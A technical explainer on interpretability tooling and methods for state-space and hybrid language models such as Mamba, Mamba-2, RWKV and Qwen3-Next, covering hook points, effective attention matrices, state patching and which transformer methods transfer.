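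huseyincavusbi reports tests in which the bridge's logits matched Hugging Face's on all three structural variants. During the review, however, the maintainer noticed that the 31B model produced loops such as "expensive and expensive", and asked for a comparison with Hugging Face's own generation to find out whether the adapter or the generation settings were at fault.

The same kind of sharing occurs in DeepSeek-V4.1. According to LMSYS, certain source layers produce the compressed keys and values, and other layers reuse them along with the indexer's selections. If several layers attend to the same distant text, they may be reusing one selection, which is weaker evidence than several independent selections.

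### Layers of different sizes

In Apple's OpenELM models, the number of attention heads and the width of the MLP both change with depth. The smallest model has 12 query heads in its first layer and 20 in its last. A tool that stores one head count for the whole model can't describe it, and activations from different layers won't stack into one array. Head 15 exists in later layers but not in the first. Summaries by layer also need care, because a layer with more heads is more likely to contain one with a high score.

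Since TransformerLens has no separate hooks for OpenELM's queries, keys and values, researchers who need them can hook the fused `qkv_proj` and split its output with the counts for that layer:

```python
n_q = config.num_query_heads[i]
n_kv = config.num_kv_heads[i]
heads = qkv.unflatten(-1, (-1, config.head_dim))
q, k, v = heads.split([n_q, n_kv, n_kv], dim=2)
```

OpenELM normalises and rotates the queries and keys after this point. The MLP's fused `proj_1` matrix changes size between layers, so a tool should read d_mlp from each layer's weights instead of from the model's configuration.

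## State-space and hybrid models

A state-space layer keeps a fixed-size state that it updates at every token, instead of a growing KV cache. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) reports that for a billion-parameter model with 8,000 tokens of context, the cache takes 256 MiB in a transformer and 13.4 MiB in Mamba, the best-known family of state-space models.

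The layer therefore has no attention weights to hook. Since a Mamba block contains only a mixer, it adds to the residual stream once:

$$r_{l+1} = r_l + \text{Mixer}_l(\text{Norm}_l(r_l))$$

This leaves no halfway stream $m_l$ either. According to the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, TransformerLens has a separate wrapper for these blocks because its standard wrapper has fixed names for attention and the MLP. The names for the residual stream before and after the block still work, and `hook_mixer_in` and `hook_mixer_out` replace the rest.

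### The state update and the readout

The mixer first widens each token's vector. In the 370-million-parameter Mamba model, a width of 1,024 becomes 2,048 channels, and each channel has its own state, a vector of 16 numbers. For one channel, the layer computes

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t \odot h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t \cdot h_t + D\, x_t$$

$$\bar{A}_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad \bar{B}_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

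The equation for $h_t$ updates the state, and the equation for $y_t$ reads from it. The sizes below are for all 2,048 channels together:

| Symbol | Meaning | Size | Changes with the token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_t$ | Input to the recurrence | 2,048 | Yes |
| $h_t$ | State | 2,048 × 16 | Yes |
| $\Delta_t$ | Step size | 2,048 | Yes |
| $A$ | Decay rates | 2,048 × 16 | No |
| $B_t$ | Write vector, which all channels share | 16 | Yes |
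| $C_t$ | Read vector, which all channels share | 16 | Yes |
| $D$ | Weight of a direct path from input to output | 2,048 | No |
| $y_t$ | Output of the recurrence | 2,048 | Yes |

The entries of $A$ are negative, so those of $\bar{A}_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and shrink the old state. The step size controls how much of the old state is kept and how much new input is added. If $A = -1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and adds $0.1 B_t x_t$, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% and adds $2 B_t x_t$. According to a comment in vLLM's code, Mamba is called a selective state-space model because the step size, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input.

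### Inside a Mamba-1 mixer

MambaLens is a port of TransformerLens for the first version of Mamba. The table follows one token through the mixer of the 370-million-parameter model, with the module names from Hugging Face's Transformers library and the hook names from MambaLens' *Mamba Lens*:

| Step | Module | Numbers per token | MambaLens hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project the normalised input | `in_proj` | 2,048 input + 2,048 gate | `hook_in_proj`, `hook_skip` |
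| Mix each channel over four tokens | `conv1d` | 2,048 | `hook_conv` |
| Apply the SiLU function | none | 2,048 | `hook_ssm_input` |
| Compute a compressed step size, $B_t$ and $C_t$ | `x_proj` | 64 + 16 + 16 | `hook_delta_1`, `hook_B`, `hook_C` |
| Expand the step size | `dt_proj` | 2,048 | `hook_delta_2` |
| Make the step size positive | none | 2,048 | `hook_delta` |
| Update the state | none | 2,048 × 16 | `hook_h.{position}` |
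| Read the state | none | 2,048 | `hook_y` |
| Add $D\,x_t$ | none | 2,048 | `hook_ssm_output` |
| Multiply by SiLU of the gate | none | 2,048 | `hook_after_skip` |
| Project back to the model's width | `out_proj` | 1,024 | `hook_out_proj` |

MambaLens' reference lists `hook_delta_2` and `hook_delta` with a width of 64, but in the accompanying code both have 2,048 entries.

TransformerLens wraps the Hugging Face mixer, so it can attach hooks only to the five modules and to the mixer as a whole. These hooks still cover most of the table. For example, the input to `out_proj` is the gated output, and a researcher can recover $B_t$ and $C_t$ by splitting the output of `x_proj`. The hooks can't access the steps between `dt_proj` and the gate that have no module of their own.

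TransformerLens' `hook_ssm_out` and MambaLens' `hook_ssm_output` are easy to confuse. `hook_ssm_out` is the output of the whole mixer, after the gate and `out_proj`, while `hook_ssm_output` comes before both. In this model their widths are 1,024 and 2,048 respectively, so the shape shows which one a script has saved.

In TransformerLens, the convolution's output has shape (batch, channels, length + 3), with channels before positions. The mixer discards the last three positions, so a script that uses index −1 to get the last token reads a discarded position instead.

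### What changes in Mamba-2

Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads and uses a single decay rate for each head. Suppose a layer has 32 heads of width 64, a state size of 128 and one shared pair of $B_t$ and $C_t$. The state then has 32 × 64 × 128 = 262,144 numbers, eight times as many as in the Mamba-1 layer above. Some models have several pairs, each shared by a group of heads, much as in grouped-query attention.

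| Step | Module | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| Project the normalised input | `in_proj` | 2,048 gate + 2,304 for $x_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ + 32 step sizes |
| Mix over nearby tokens | `conv1d` | 2,304 |
| Update and read the state | none | 2,048 |
| Apply the gate and normalise | `norm` | 2,048 |
| Project back to the model's width | `out_proj` | The model's width |

Mamba-2 has no `x_proj` or `dt_proj`. To get the step size, a tool has to take the last 32 numbers of `in_proj`'s output, add the learned `dt_bias` and apply softplus, which makes them positive. $B_t$ and $C_t$ come from the output of the convolution, after trimming and SiLU. The gate is the second part of `in_proj`'s output in Mamba-1 but the first in Mamba-2, so a splitting function copied from one to the other will mislabel it.

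The inner normalisation has two inputs, the recurrence's output and the gate. TransformerLens wraps such modules with a separate hook for each input, which makes the ungated output easier to access than in Mamba-1. It calls the module `inner_norm` to distinguish it from the normalisation before the mixer. The inner normalisation rescales all the heads it covers together, so attribution to individual heads requires saving its scale, as in OLMo 2.

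These lists won't fit every later version. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a blog post on the next design, describes new normalisations of $B_t$ and $C_t$. The design also drops the short convolution, so a tool that requires `conv1d` in every mixer will fail on it.

### Why the state is hard to reach

An ordinary hook can't read the state because the state is never a module's input or output. For a 1,000-token prompt, the states of one Mamba-1 layer contain 33 million numbers, 16 times as many as the outputs $y_t$. A fused kernel saves time by keeping the state in the GPU's fast on-chip memory and writing only the outputs and the final state to main memory. Mamba-2's kernel splits the prompt into chunks and does most of the work within each chunk by matrix multiplication, so it doesn't compute a separate state for most tokens.

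Hugging Face's Mamba code imports such kernels if the user has installed them, and otherwise falls back on slower PyTorch code. The fast path passes some modules' weights directly to the kernels without calling the modules, so hooks on those modules don't run. The same script can therefore record the convolution on a laptop and miss it on a GPU server. TransformerLens avoids this by always using the PyTorch path.

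That path makes the module hooks work, but the state is still a local variable inside a function. To expose it, a tool has to run the recurrence itself and put a hook point in the loop. In simplified form, MambaLens does this:

```python
h = torch.zeros(batch, channels, state_size)
for t in range(length):
    h = A_bar[:, t] * h + B_bar[:, t] * x[:, t, :, None]
    h = hook_h(h, position=t)
    y[:, t] = (h * C[:, t, None, :]).sum(-1)
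```

Each position has its own hook, so `blocks.3.hook_h.2` is the hook for the fourth layer's state after the third token. Setting `fast_ssm=True` makes MambaLens use the fast kernel but turns off the hooks for the state, $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$, $y_t$ and the final step size. Another option, `fast_conv=True`, turns off `hook_conv`.

Saving the state at every layer and token takes a lot of memory. For 1,000 tokens and all 48 layers, it comes to about 1.6 billion numbers, 32 times as many as the residual stream at the same layers.

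A researcher who needs the state at only one position can get it with less computation by running the prompt up to that token with `use_cache=True`. The final state is then in the cache, even with a fast kernel, because the model needs it to continue generating. How to read it depends on the version of Transformers, since *Release v5.5.0*, the notes for a 2026 release, lists a new native cache for Mamba and hybrid models among its breaking changes. PyTorch describes the state as updated in place, so a stored reference could show the state after the last generated token instead. A script should therefore save a copy with `.clone()`.

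### Effective attention

Although a state-space layer computes no attention weights, unrolling the recurrence gives an equivalent matrix. Starting from $h_0 = 0$, the first states of a channel are

$$h_1 = \bar{B}_1 x_1$$

$$h_2 = \bar{A}_2 \odot \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{B}_2 x_2$$

$$h_3 = \bar{A}_3 \odot \bar{A}_2 \odot \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{A}_3 \odot \bar{B}_2 x_2 + \bar{B}_3 x_3$$

Each earlier input survives as its own term, shrunk by every decay since the model wrote it. Reading the state with $C_i$ therefore gives a weighted sum of the inputs:

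$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, x_j + D\, x_i, \qquad M_{ij} = C_i \cdot \left(\prod_{t=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_t \odot \bar{B}_j\right)$$

The weight $M_{ij}$ is the effective attention from token $i$ to token $j$. This works because the output is linear in $x$ once the model has computed the decays and the read and write vectors. The post *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* points out that it doesn't work for general nonlinear recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

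In Mamba-1, every channel has its own matrix, so the 370-million-parameter model has 2,048 in each layer. Mamba-2 needs only one per head, because the decay is a single number $a_t$ that comes out of the dot product. If the rows of $C$ and $B$ hold the vectors for each token, the matrix is

$$M = L \odot (C B^\top), \qquad L_{ij} = \begin{cases} \prod_{t=j+1}^{i} a_t & \text{if } j \le i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

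Here $C_i$ acts like a query, $B_j$ like a key and $x_j$ like a value. The matrix $L$ combines the causal mask with the decay.

Take three tokens with a decay of 0.5, $B = C = 1$ and a step size of 1. Every entry of $C B^\top$ is 1, so

$$M = L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the matrix sum to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. With inputs of 4, 2 and 1, the recurrence gives states of 4, 4 and 3. The last row gives the same final state, $0.25 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 3$.

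Without a softmax, the rows need not sum to one, and entries can be negative because $C_i \cdot B_j$ can be. A plot that rescales the last row to $1/7$, $2/7$ and $4/7$ keeps the proportions but hides that the layer writes more strongly at the third token than at the first.

TransformerLens can compute the matrix for Mamba-2 from a cached run:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.mamba2 import (
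    compute_effective_attention,
)
M = compute_effective_attention(bridge, cache, layer=5, include_dt_scaling=True)
```

By default, the function returns $L \odot (C B^\top)$, which omits the step size $\Delta_j$, although the model writes $\Delta_j B_j$ into the state. A token with a tiny step size can therefore look important even though the model hardly stored it. Setting `include_dt_scaling=True` multiplies column $j$ by $\Delta_j$, and the result reproduces the recurrence's output once $D\,x_i$ is added. Comparing that sum with the first input of the inner normalisation is a good test of a new adapter.

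Even the exact matrix describes only part of the mixer. The input $x_j$ has already been through the convolution, so column $j$ contains information from several tokens up to and including $j$. The gate then rescales the output, and can nearly remove a contribution that looks large in $M$. Changing token $j$ would also change its step size, which affects how much of the earlier text the state keeps.

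The memory needed grows with the square of the prompt length, which state-space models were meant to avoid. At 2,000 tokens, each head's matrix has 4 million entries. A 48-layer model with 32 heads per layer would need 6 billion entries, or about 25 GB at four bytes each. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.mamba2 module*, leaving out the `layer` argument returns the matrices for all layers, so it is safer to request one layer at a time. The library recommends the function only for prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens.

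### Patching an output, a write or a state

Unlike a transformer's activation at one token position, a recurrent state contains everything the layer has kept from the earlier text, and the layer uses it to compute every later state.

The toy layer shows the difference. Suppose a second run has inputs of 8, 2 and 1, so it differs from the first only at token 1. Its outputs are 8, 6 and 4. The table shows what happens to the first run after various changes at token 2:

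| Change at token 2 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Replace the input with the second run's | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Replace the output with the second run's | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Replace the state with the second run's | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Skip writing token 2 to the state | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Replacing the output changes only one position in this layer, though later layers may still carry the change forward. Replacing the state also changes the third output, and in this example fully reproduces the second run from token 2 onwards. But the runs have the same input at token 2, so the difference that the patch moved came from token 1, and the patch's effect does not measure what token 2 contributed.

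Skipping the second token's write to the state isolates that token's contribution. The third output falls by 1, which is $M_{32}\, x_2 = 0.5 \times 2$. To test a token's contribution across two runs, a tool can subtract the token's write, $\bar{B}_t x_t$, from the state in one run and add the corresponding write from the other, leaving the rest of the state unchanged.

MambaLens' example code patches the state between runs on two versions of a prompt about Emma and Shelby that differ only in who "gave an apple to" the other. The states before the changed name are identical in both runs, so patching them must have exactly zero effect, which is a convenient way to check the code. From the name onwards, every state can carry the difference, so a strong effect several words later doesn't mean that the model processed the name there. If the effect disappears from one position to the next, the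 layer's last important read of the state probably happened at the earlier position.

The example runs the model once for every layer and position. For comparison, it repeats the experiment on the input to each layer. MambaLens has two hooks for that input. Editing `hook_resid_pre` changes the residual stream, whereas editing `hook_layer_input` changes only what the mixer receives. Besides the write at that token, either edit changes the gate, the step size, $B_t$ and $C_t$, and it reaches the next three tokens through the convolution.

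Information from the original run can also bypass a state patch through the convolution. After the researcher replaces the state at token $t$, the convolution still mixes projected inputs from the original run into the next few tokens. To replace all of the layer's memory, the patch must also include the last three inputs to the convolution. Patching both the state and these inputs in every layer of a Mamba model replaces all the information that later tokens receive from the past.

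Since the state has a fixed size, the two prompts don't need the same number of tokens. MambaLens allows different lengths but warns that this is slightly suspect. The state may contain traces of how long ago each word appeared, so a researcher could mistake an effect of the difference in length for an effect of the content.

### Tools and their limits

MambaLens gives the most detailed access to Mamba-1, but it runs its own implementation of the model and doesn't cover Mamba-2. The package is at version 0.0.4.

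When Larson announced TransformerLens 3.0 in April 2026, he called its state-space and hybrid support "rough, proof-of-concept implementations" and listed fuller support as a goal for the following year. By early September 2026, the repository had gained an optional eager scan for Mamba-1, which computes the recurrence step by step in PyTorch, and adapters for the Technology Innovation Institute's FalconMamba and IBM's Bamba.

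The commit notes for FalconMamba show that a recomputed recurrence can be wrong if it omits a normalisation. The model has the same module paths as Mamba-1, but it normalises $B_t$, $C_t$ and the compressed step size. This normalisation has no learned weights, so it doesn't appear in the module tree or the weight files. When the developers deliberately left it out, the scan's error rose from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001. They ran this test on a tiny model and had not yet verified the 7-billion-parameter version.

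During text generation, TransformerLens' convolution hook fires only on the prompt pass, because for later tokens Hugging Face's Mamba code reads the convolution's weights directly instead of calling the module. A hook that changes the convolution's output would affect how the model processes the prompt and then silently stop working. TransformerLens suggests calling `forward()` token by token instead of `generate()`, or computing the convolution by hand from the cached inputs.

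candle-mi, the Rust library, supports RWKV, another family of recurrent language models. Its state is a matrix for each head that accumulates products of keys and values. candle-mi's *Hook Point Reference and Intervention Walkthrough* lists hooks for the state, the decay and effective attention. The state hook has no position dimension, so it returns one state for the whole prompt. Apart from the embedding, all the RWKV hooks are read-only. Researchers can skip or scale the write at chosen tokens, but they can't replace a state with one from another run.

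candle-mi also processes its effective attention before returning it, setting negative entries to zero and making each row sum to one. A row of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2 would become 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The result looks like ordinary attention but no longer reproduces the layer's output, so it isn't comparable with TransformerLens' matrix for Mamba-2.

| Tool | Recurrent models | Access to the state | Main limit |
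|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLens | Mamba-1 | Read and replace at every token | Slow, and fast kernels turn off the state hooks |
| TransformerLens | Mamba-1, Mamba-2, FalconMamba and several hybrids | No state hook in the standard wrappers | Some hooks fire only on the prompt pass |
| candle-mi | RWKV-6 and RWKV-7 | Read at the end, skip or scale writes | No state patching |

A later candle-mi release, 0.1.14, still lists only these two RWKV versions. The developer describes it as the only interpretability toolkit that they know of with hooks for recurrent models, but MambaLens and TransformerLens also have them. Candle-mi recomputes the full text for every generated token, which is slow but useful because an intervention stays active throughout generation.

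### Gated linear attention in Qwen

Most recent models with recurrent layers are hybrids that also contain attention. Raschka's *hybrid attention* describes Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, in which three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, precede each full-attention layer. Qwen3.5 has the same ratio. The full-attention layers let the model look up individual tokens, while the linear-attention layers process most of the sequence more efficiently.

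Linear attention has queries, keys and values but stores the past in a state matrix $S_t$. DeltaNet also corrects what it has stored. Before it writes a new value under a key, it erases some of the old value under that key. With a decay $\alpha_t$ and a write strength $\beta_t$, the gated version is

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

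The TransformerLens module `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_delta_net` lists hooks for almost every quantity in these equations except the state. `hook_beta` is the write strength, and `hook_log_decay` is the logarithm of the decay, so a value of −0.7 keeps about half the state. `hook_recurrence_out` is the output $o_t$ before the gate and normalisation.

In these layers, `hook_q` captures the query after a short convolution has mixed it with earlier tokens, so it isn't comparable to `hook_q` in a full-attention layer, which is the direct output of the query projection. The comparable tensor is at `hook_q_pre_conv`. During generation, only the hooks on the layer's input and output fire.

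The library can also compute an effective attention matrix for these layers, using

$$M_{ij} = (q_i \cdot k_j)\,\beta_j \prod_{t=j+1}^{i} \alpha_t$$

The documentation warns that this is approximate, because the model normalises queries and keys inside its kernel and the hooks record them before that step. More importantly, the formula omits the erase factor, the bracketed term in the update for $S_t$. Frankenstein Transformer's *Source code for src.model.attention.gated.deltanet_attn*, the code documentation of a small project, includes that factor in its version of the DeltaNet update.

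Suppose two tokens have the same key of length 1, a write strength of 1 and no decay, and the query at the second token equals that key. The second write completely replaces the first, so the true weights are 0 and 1. TransformerLens' formula gives 1 and 1. The exact weight is

$$M_{ij} = \beta_j \left(\prod_{t=j+1}^{i} \alpha_t\right) k_j^\top \left[\prod_{t=j+1}^{i} \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right)\right] q_i$$

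with the matrices in the order of the tokens. The error should be largest when a text updates the same piece of information several times, which is when a researcher might most want to see what the layer has forgotten.

### Writing a loop that works on hybrids

Many scripts assume that every layer has an attention module:

```python
for layer in model.model.layers:
    layer.self_attn.register_forward_hook(save)
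```

On the text-only version of Qwen3.5, this stops at the first layer with an `AttributeError`, because layers 0, 1 and 2 have `linear_attn` instead. In some other hybrids the attribute exists but is `None`, so a `hasattr` check passes and the script fails on the next step.

Skipping the layers that cause an error creates a less obvious problem. In a 48-layer model with Qwen's pattern, the script would save 12 activations in a list, and item 5 would come from layer 23. It is safer to read each layer's type from the configuration and store the results under the real layer number:

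```python
from functools import partial

MIXER = {
    "full_attention": "self_attn",
    "linear_attention": "linear_attn",
    "attention": "self_attn",
    "mamba": "mamba",
}
cache = {}

def save(i, kind, module, args, output):
    value = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    cache[i] = (kind, value.detach().clone())

config = model.config.get_text_config()
kinds = getattr(config, "layer_types", None) or config.layers_block_type

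for i, kind in enumerate(kinds):
    mixer = getattr(model.model.layers[i], MIXER[kind])
    mixer.register_forward_hook(partial(save, i, kind))
```

The first two entries in `MIXER` cover Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. The other two cover Bamba, where `layers_block_type` determines whether a layer uses Mamba-2 or attention. IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids also combine Mamba-2 with attention and follow the same pattern, though the names are worth confirming in the printed tree. An unknown layer type raises a `KeyError`, which alerts the user to it.

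Everything this loop saves has the same width as the residual stream, so a researcher can compare how much attention and recurrent layers add to the stream. In Granite, the comparison has to include the multiplier that the model applies before each addition. Anything specific to one layer type, such as an attention pattern, needs a second check on `kind`.

TransformerLens handles the differences by marking modules as optional. Its Qwen3.5 adapter lists both `attn` and `linear_attn`, and each layer keeps the one it has. In Bamba, the Mamba-2 module is named `mixer`, so the standard names still vary between hybrids. A loop over `blocks.{i}.attn` fails for the same reason as the loop over `self_attn`. A change from around August 2026 also removes hook aliases from layers that lack the corresponding module. For both Qwen designs, the library turns off folding normalisation gains into the weights,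 so anyone analysing the weights has to include the gains separately.

To generate text, a hybrid model must cache a state for its recurrent layers and keys and values for its attention layers. According to the commit notes for Bamba, TransformerLens' generation loop was originally written for Mamba-1's cache and crashed on hybrids. The developers fixed this, but Bamba's generated text still differed from Hugging Face's at the last token of a test. They traced the difference to the model itself. On a tiny, untrained copy, turning the cache on or off in Hugging Face's own code changed values in the attention layer by up to 0.019, while the two most likely tokens were only 0.0027 apart. A mismatch in generated text is therefore weak evidence of a wrong mapping unless both runs use the cache in the same way.

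State patching also has a narrower effect in a hybrid model. Replacing the state of every recurrent layer leaves the attention layers with keys and values from the original text, so attention can still carry the information the patch was supposed to remove to later tokens. A complete swap has to include those keys and values, which again requires the prompts to have matching positions.

Some hybrids combine both mechanisms inside one layer. Bae and colleagues call these intra-layer hybrids and give Falcon-H1 and Hymba as examples, where some heads use attention and others use Mamba. The loop above would record only one of the two branches, so the tool needs a list of modules for each type. Attribution also depends on how the model joins the branches. If it adds two finished outputs, each is a separate contribution to the stream, apart from any scaling. If it concatenates the branches' outputs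 before a shared output projection, the tool must first multiply each one by its own slice of the projection matrix.

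## Which methods still work on recurrent models

A method that assumes a transformer can give misleading results on a Mamba layer, even when the hook records the right tensor. Most experiments that test for this problem are from 2024 and compare Mamba with a transformer of similar size. Methods that need only a residual stream transferred almost unchanged, but those that rely on attention weights needed a substitute, and the substitutes are weaker.

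| Method | Result on recurrent models | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Carried over | Mamba's early layers decode the input token |
| Tuned lens | Carried over | Needs training for each layer |
| Linear probes | Carried over | Near chance on some arithmetic, as in a transformer |
| Steering the residual stream | Carried over | Somewhat smaller effects |
| Activation patching | Carried over | No component specialises in recalling facts |
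| Editing facts in the weights | Carried over after adaptation | Depends on the matrix and the layer |
| Circuit discovery | Carried over after adaptation | One task on one small model |
| Sparse autoencoders on the state | Mixed after adaptation | Chance results on two of four models |
| Attention knockout | Failed for single pairs of tokens | Only a coarser version works |
| Attention maps | Need a substitute | The substitute leaves out parts of the layer |

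### Lenses and probes

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied the logit lens to Mamba and RWKV-v4 and measured the perplexity of the prediction at each layer. Perplexity was similar in later layers, but much higher for Mamba in early ones. Mamba reuses its embedding table as its output matrix, so an early residual stream, which is still close to the embedding, decodes to the input token. The other models in the comparison have separate tables, so the problem seems to come from the shared table, not from recurrence.

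The logit lens isn't fully reliable on transformers either. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on GPT-Neo-2.7B it favours some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network. Their tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix $T_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{logits}_l = W_U\, \text{Norm}_{\text{final}}(T_l\, r_{l+1} + b_l)$$

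Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4. As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. Even with the tuned lens, Mamba had higher perplexity than the other models at the same relative depth. They tentatively attribute this to the shared table too.

Their probing experiment tested whether a simple classifier can recover a correct answer that the model doesn't give. They fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same data, on eleven tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained linear probes on the residual stream for easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores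 a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

Six probing methods averaged 0.71 to 0.78 across tasks on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on BTLM. (The summary table lists 0.52 for one of the BTLM probes, but its results on individual tasks average 0.71.) Probes on both models did well on sentiment and stayed close to chance on modular addition and squaring. A related method, which flags hard Bob examples as anomalies, did slightly worse on Mamba, scoring 0.76 to 0.82 compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

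### Steering the stream and the state

Paulo and colleagues tested steering on questions with two answer choices, covering seven behaviours such as sycophancy and survival instinct. They steered the residual stream with the difference between the average activations for the two answers. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and sycophancy barely changed in either model. These figures come from the best layer for each setting, so a researcher who fixes the layer in advance should expect smaller changes. In a second pair of models, RWKV-v5 7B responded less strongly than Llama 2 7B but more consistently.

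They also steered the recurrent state with the same difference of averages, which changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. One likely reason is that a vector added to the residual stream already changes the state. The state can also hold an instruction. The researchers subtracted the state for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French" and added half of the result to RWKV's state once, just before its reply. The model then told a story in French about dogs. In a transformer, they would normally have added the steering vector at every generated token.

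Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for steering in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They identify layer 20 of Mamba-130M as a bottleneck and multiply selected activations there by 2 or 5. They repeated the procedure on other models and report an average gain of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks.

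Some details give reason for caution about these results. The filter for sensitive activations kept 668 of 768, so it hardly narrowed the choice. The paper reports that Mamba's biggest gain was 17.5%, on the instruction-following test IFEval, but it also reports an average gain of 23.32%, and an average can't exceed the biggest gain. In a separate table, steering layer 20 gives 72.5% on IFEval, the same as the unsteered model, while steering the neighbouring layers lowers accuracy to between 59% and 69%. The table suggests that steering layer 20 doesn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show a benefit.

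### Patching and editing facts

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested activation patching on 400 facts in Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. A clean prompt might begin "Michael Jordan professionally played", and the corrupted one would name Pelé instead. They measured how much of the correct answer's probability each patch restored:

$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

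As in transformers, patching the residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. The recurrence's output mattered mainly at the second of these places, much like attention in a transformer.

In Pythia, the MLP outputs have strong effects at the subject but not at the end of the prompt, which suggests that the MLPs recall the fact. No component of a Mamba layer clearly showed that pattern. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak. Patching can therefore find the layers and tokens involved in Mamba, but it separates the roles of the components less cleanly than in Pythia.

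In the same study, Sharma and colleagues adapted ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a rank-one update to one matrix. ROME takes the vector that enters the matrix at the subject's last token and finds an output vector that would make the model give a chosen false answer. The update makes the matrix map the first vector approximately to the second. In a transformer, ROME edits the MLP's down projection. Mamba has no MLP, so the researchers tried three alternatives on 2,000 facts: the part of the input projection that feeds the convolution, the part that feeds the gate, and the output projection.

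Edits to each of the three matrices worked across a range of early and middle layers, though edits to the gate part failed abruptly at some middle layers. Editing the output projection gave the best overall score, which combines success on the original prompt, success on rephrased prompts and the absence of changes to related facts. The Hugging Face version of Mamba stores both input parts in `in_proj`, so an edit to one of them must change only its half of the rows. A successful edit doesn't prove that the model stored the fact in that matrix. Earlier work on transformers found that the best places to edit often differ from those that patching identifies.

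A third test was whether a linear function could replace the model's computation of an answer from a subject. A function estimated from five examples could do this for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia.

Sharma and colleagues speculate that these similarities arise because models that read text from left to right can't recognise a subject until they reach its end. If so, other recurrent models should show the same pattern, but the study included only one.

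### Tracing a circuit through Mamba

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tried to trace how a 370-million-parameter Mamba model completes a sentence with the correct name. A typical prompt began "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office" and ended with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", where the answer is "Lucas". The model completed about 96% of the prompts correctly.

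The first experiment replaced each layer's input, one token at a time, with the input from a prompt that had a different answer. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. The second experiment blocked all layers from moving task-specific information between tokens, then unblocked one layer at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of unblocked layers, but layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets. Layer 0 therefore seems to process each token separately in most cases, which the first experiment couldn't have shown.

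In layer 39, they separately patched the convolution's contributions from the current token and from each earlier one. The contribution that mattered came from the previous token. The layer passed each name to the recurrence one position late, so the information about "Isaac" entered the state at the comma. The convolution spans four tokens, but in this model the weights for the most distant one were always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code.

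To test this directly, the researchers averaged the recurrence's input at the token after the name, for each name at each position in the sentence. Subtracting the original name's average from this input and adding another name's made the model prefer the new answer more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three names in a prompt were interchangeable, but they worked much less well for the fourth and fifth, which repeat earlier names. An experiment that patched only the name's own token would have missed this effect in layer 39.

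They also adapted two automatic methods. Edge attribution patching estimates how important a connection is from the change in one layer's output and the gradient at another layer's input. Mamba has no attention heads, so the connections ran between whole layers. The researchers kept the smallest set of connections that reached 85% accuracy, then used ACDC, which tests connections one by one, to prune the parts inside each layer. The pruned set scored 88% on new prompts and again included the one-position shift. Neither method shows what the remaining parts do, and the role of the layers before and after layer 39 is still largely unknown.

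Hybrid models, which combine Mamba with attention, may use a different circuit from this one. Bae and colleagues found that hybrids retrieve information from long contexts much better than Mamba alone. A hybrid could look up the name in an attention layer and have no bottleneck like layer 39.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, in the hope that each has a single meaning. SAEs work on any vector, so a residual-stream SAE needs no adaptation for Mamba.

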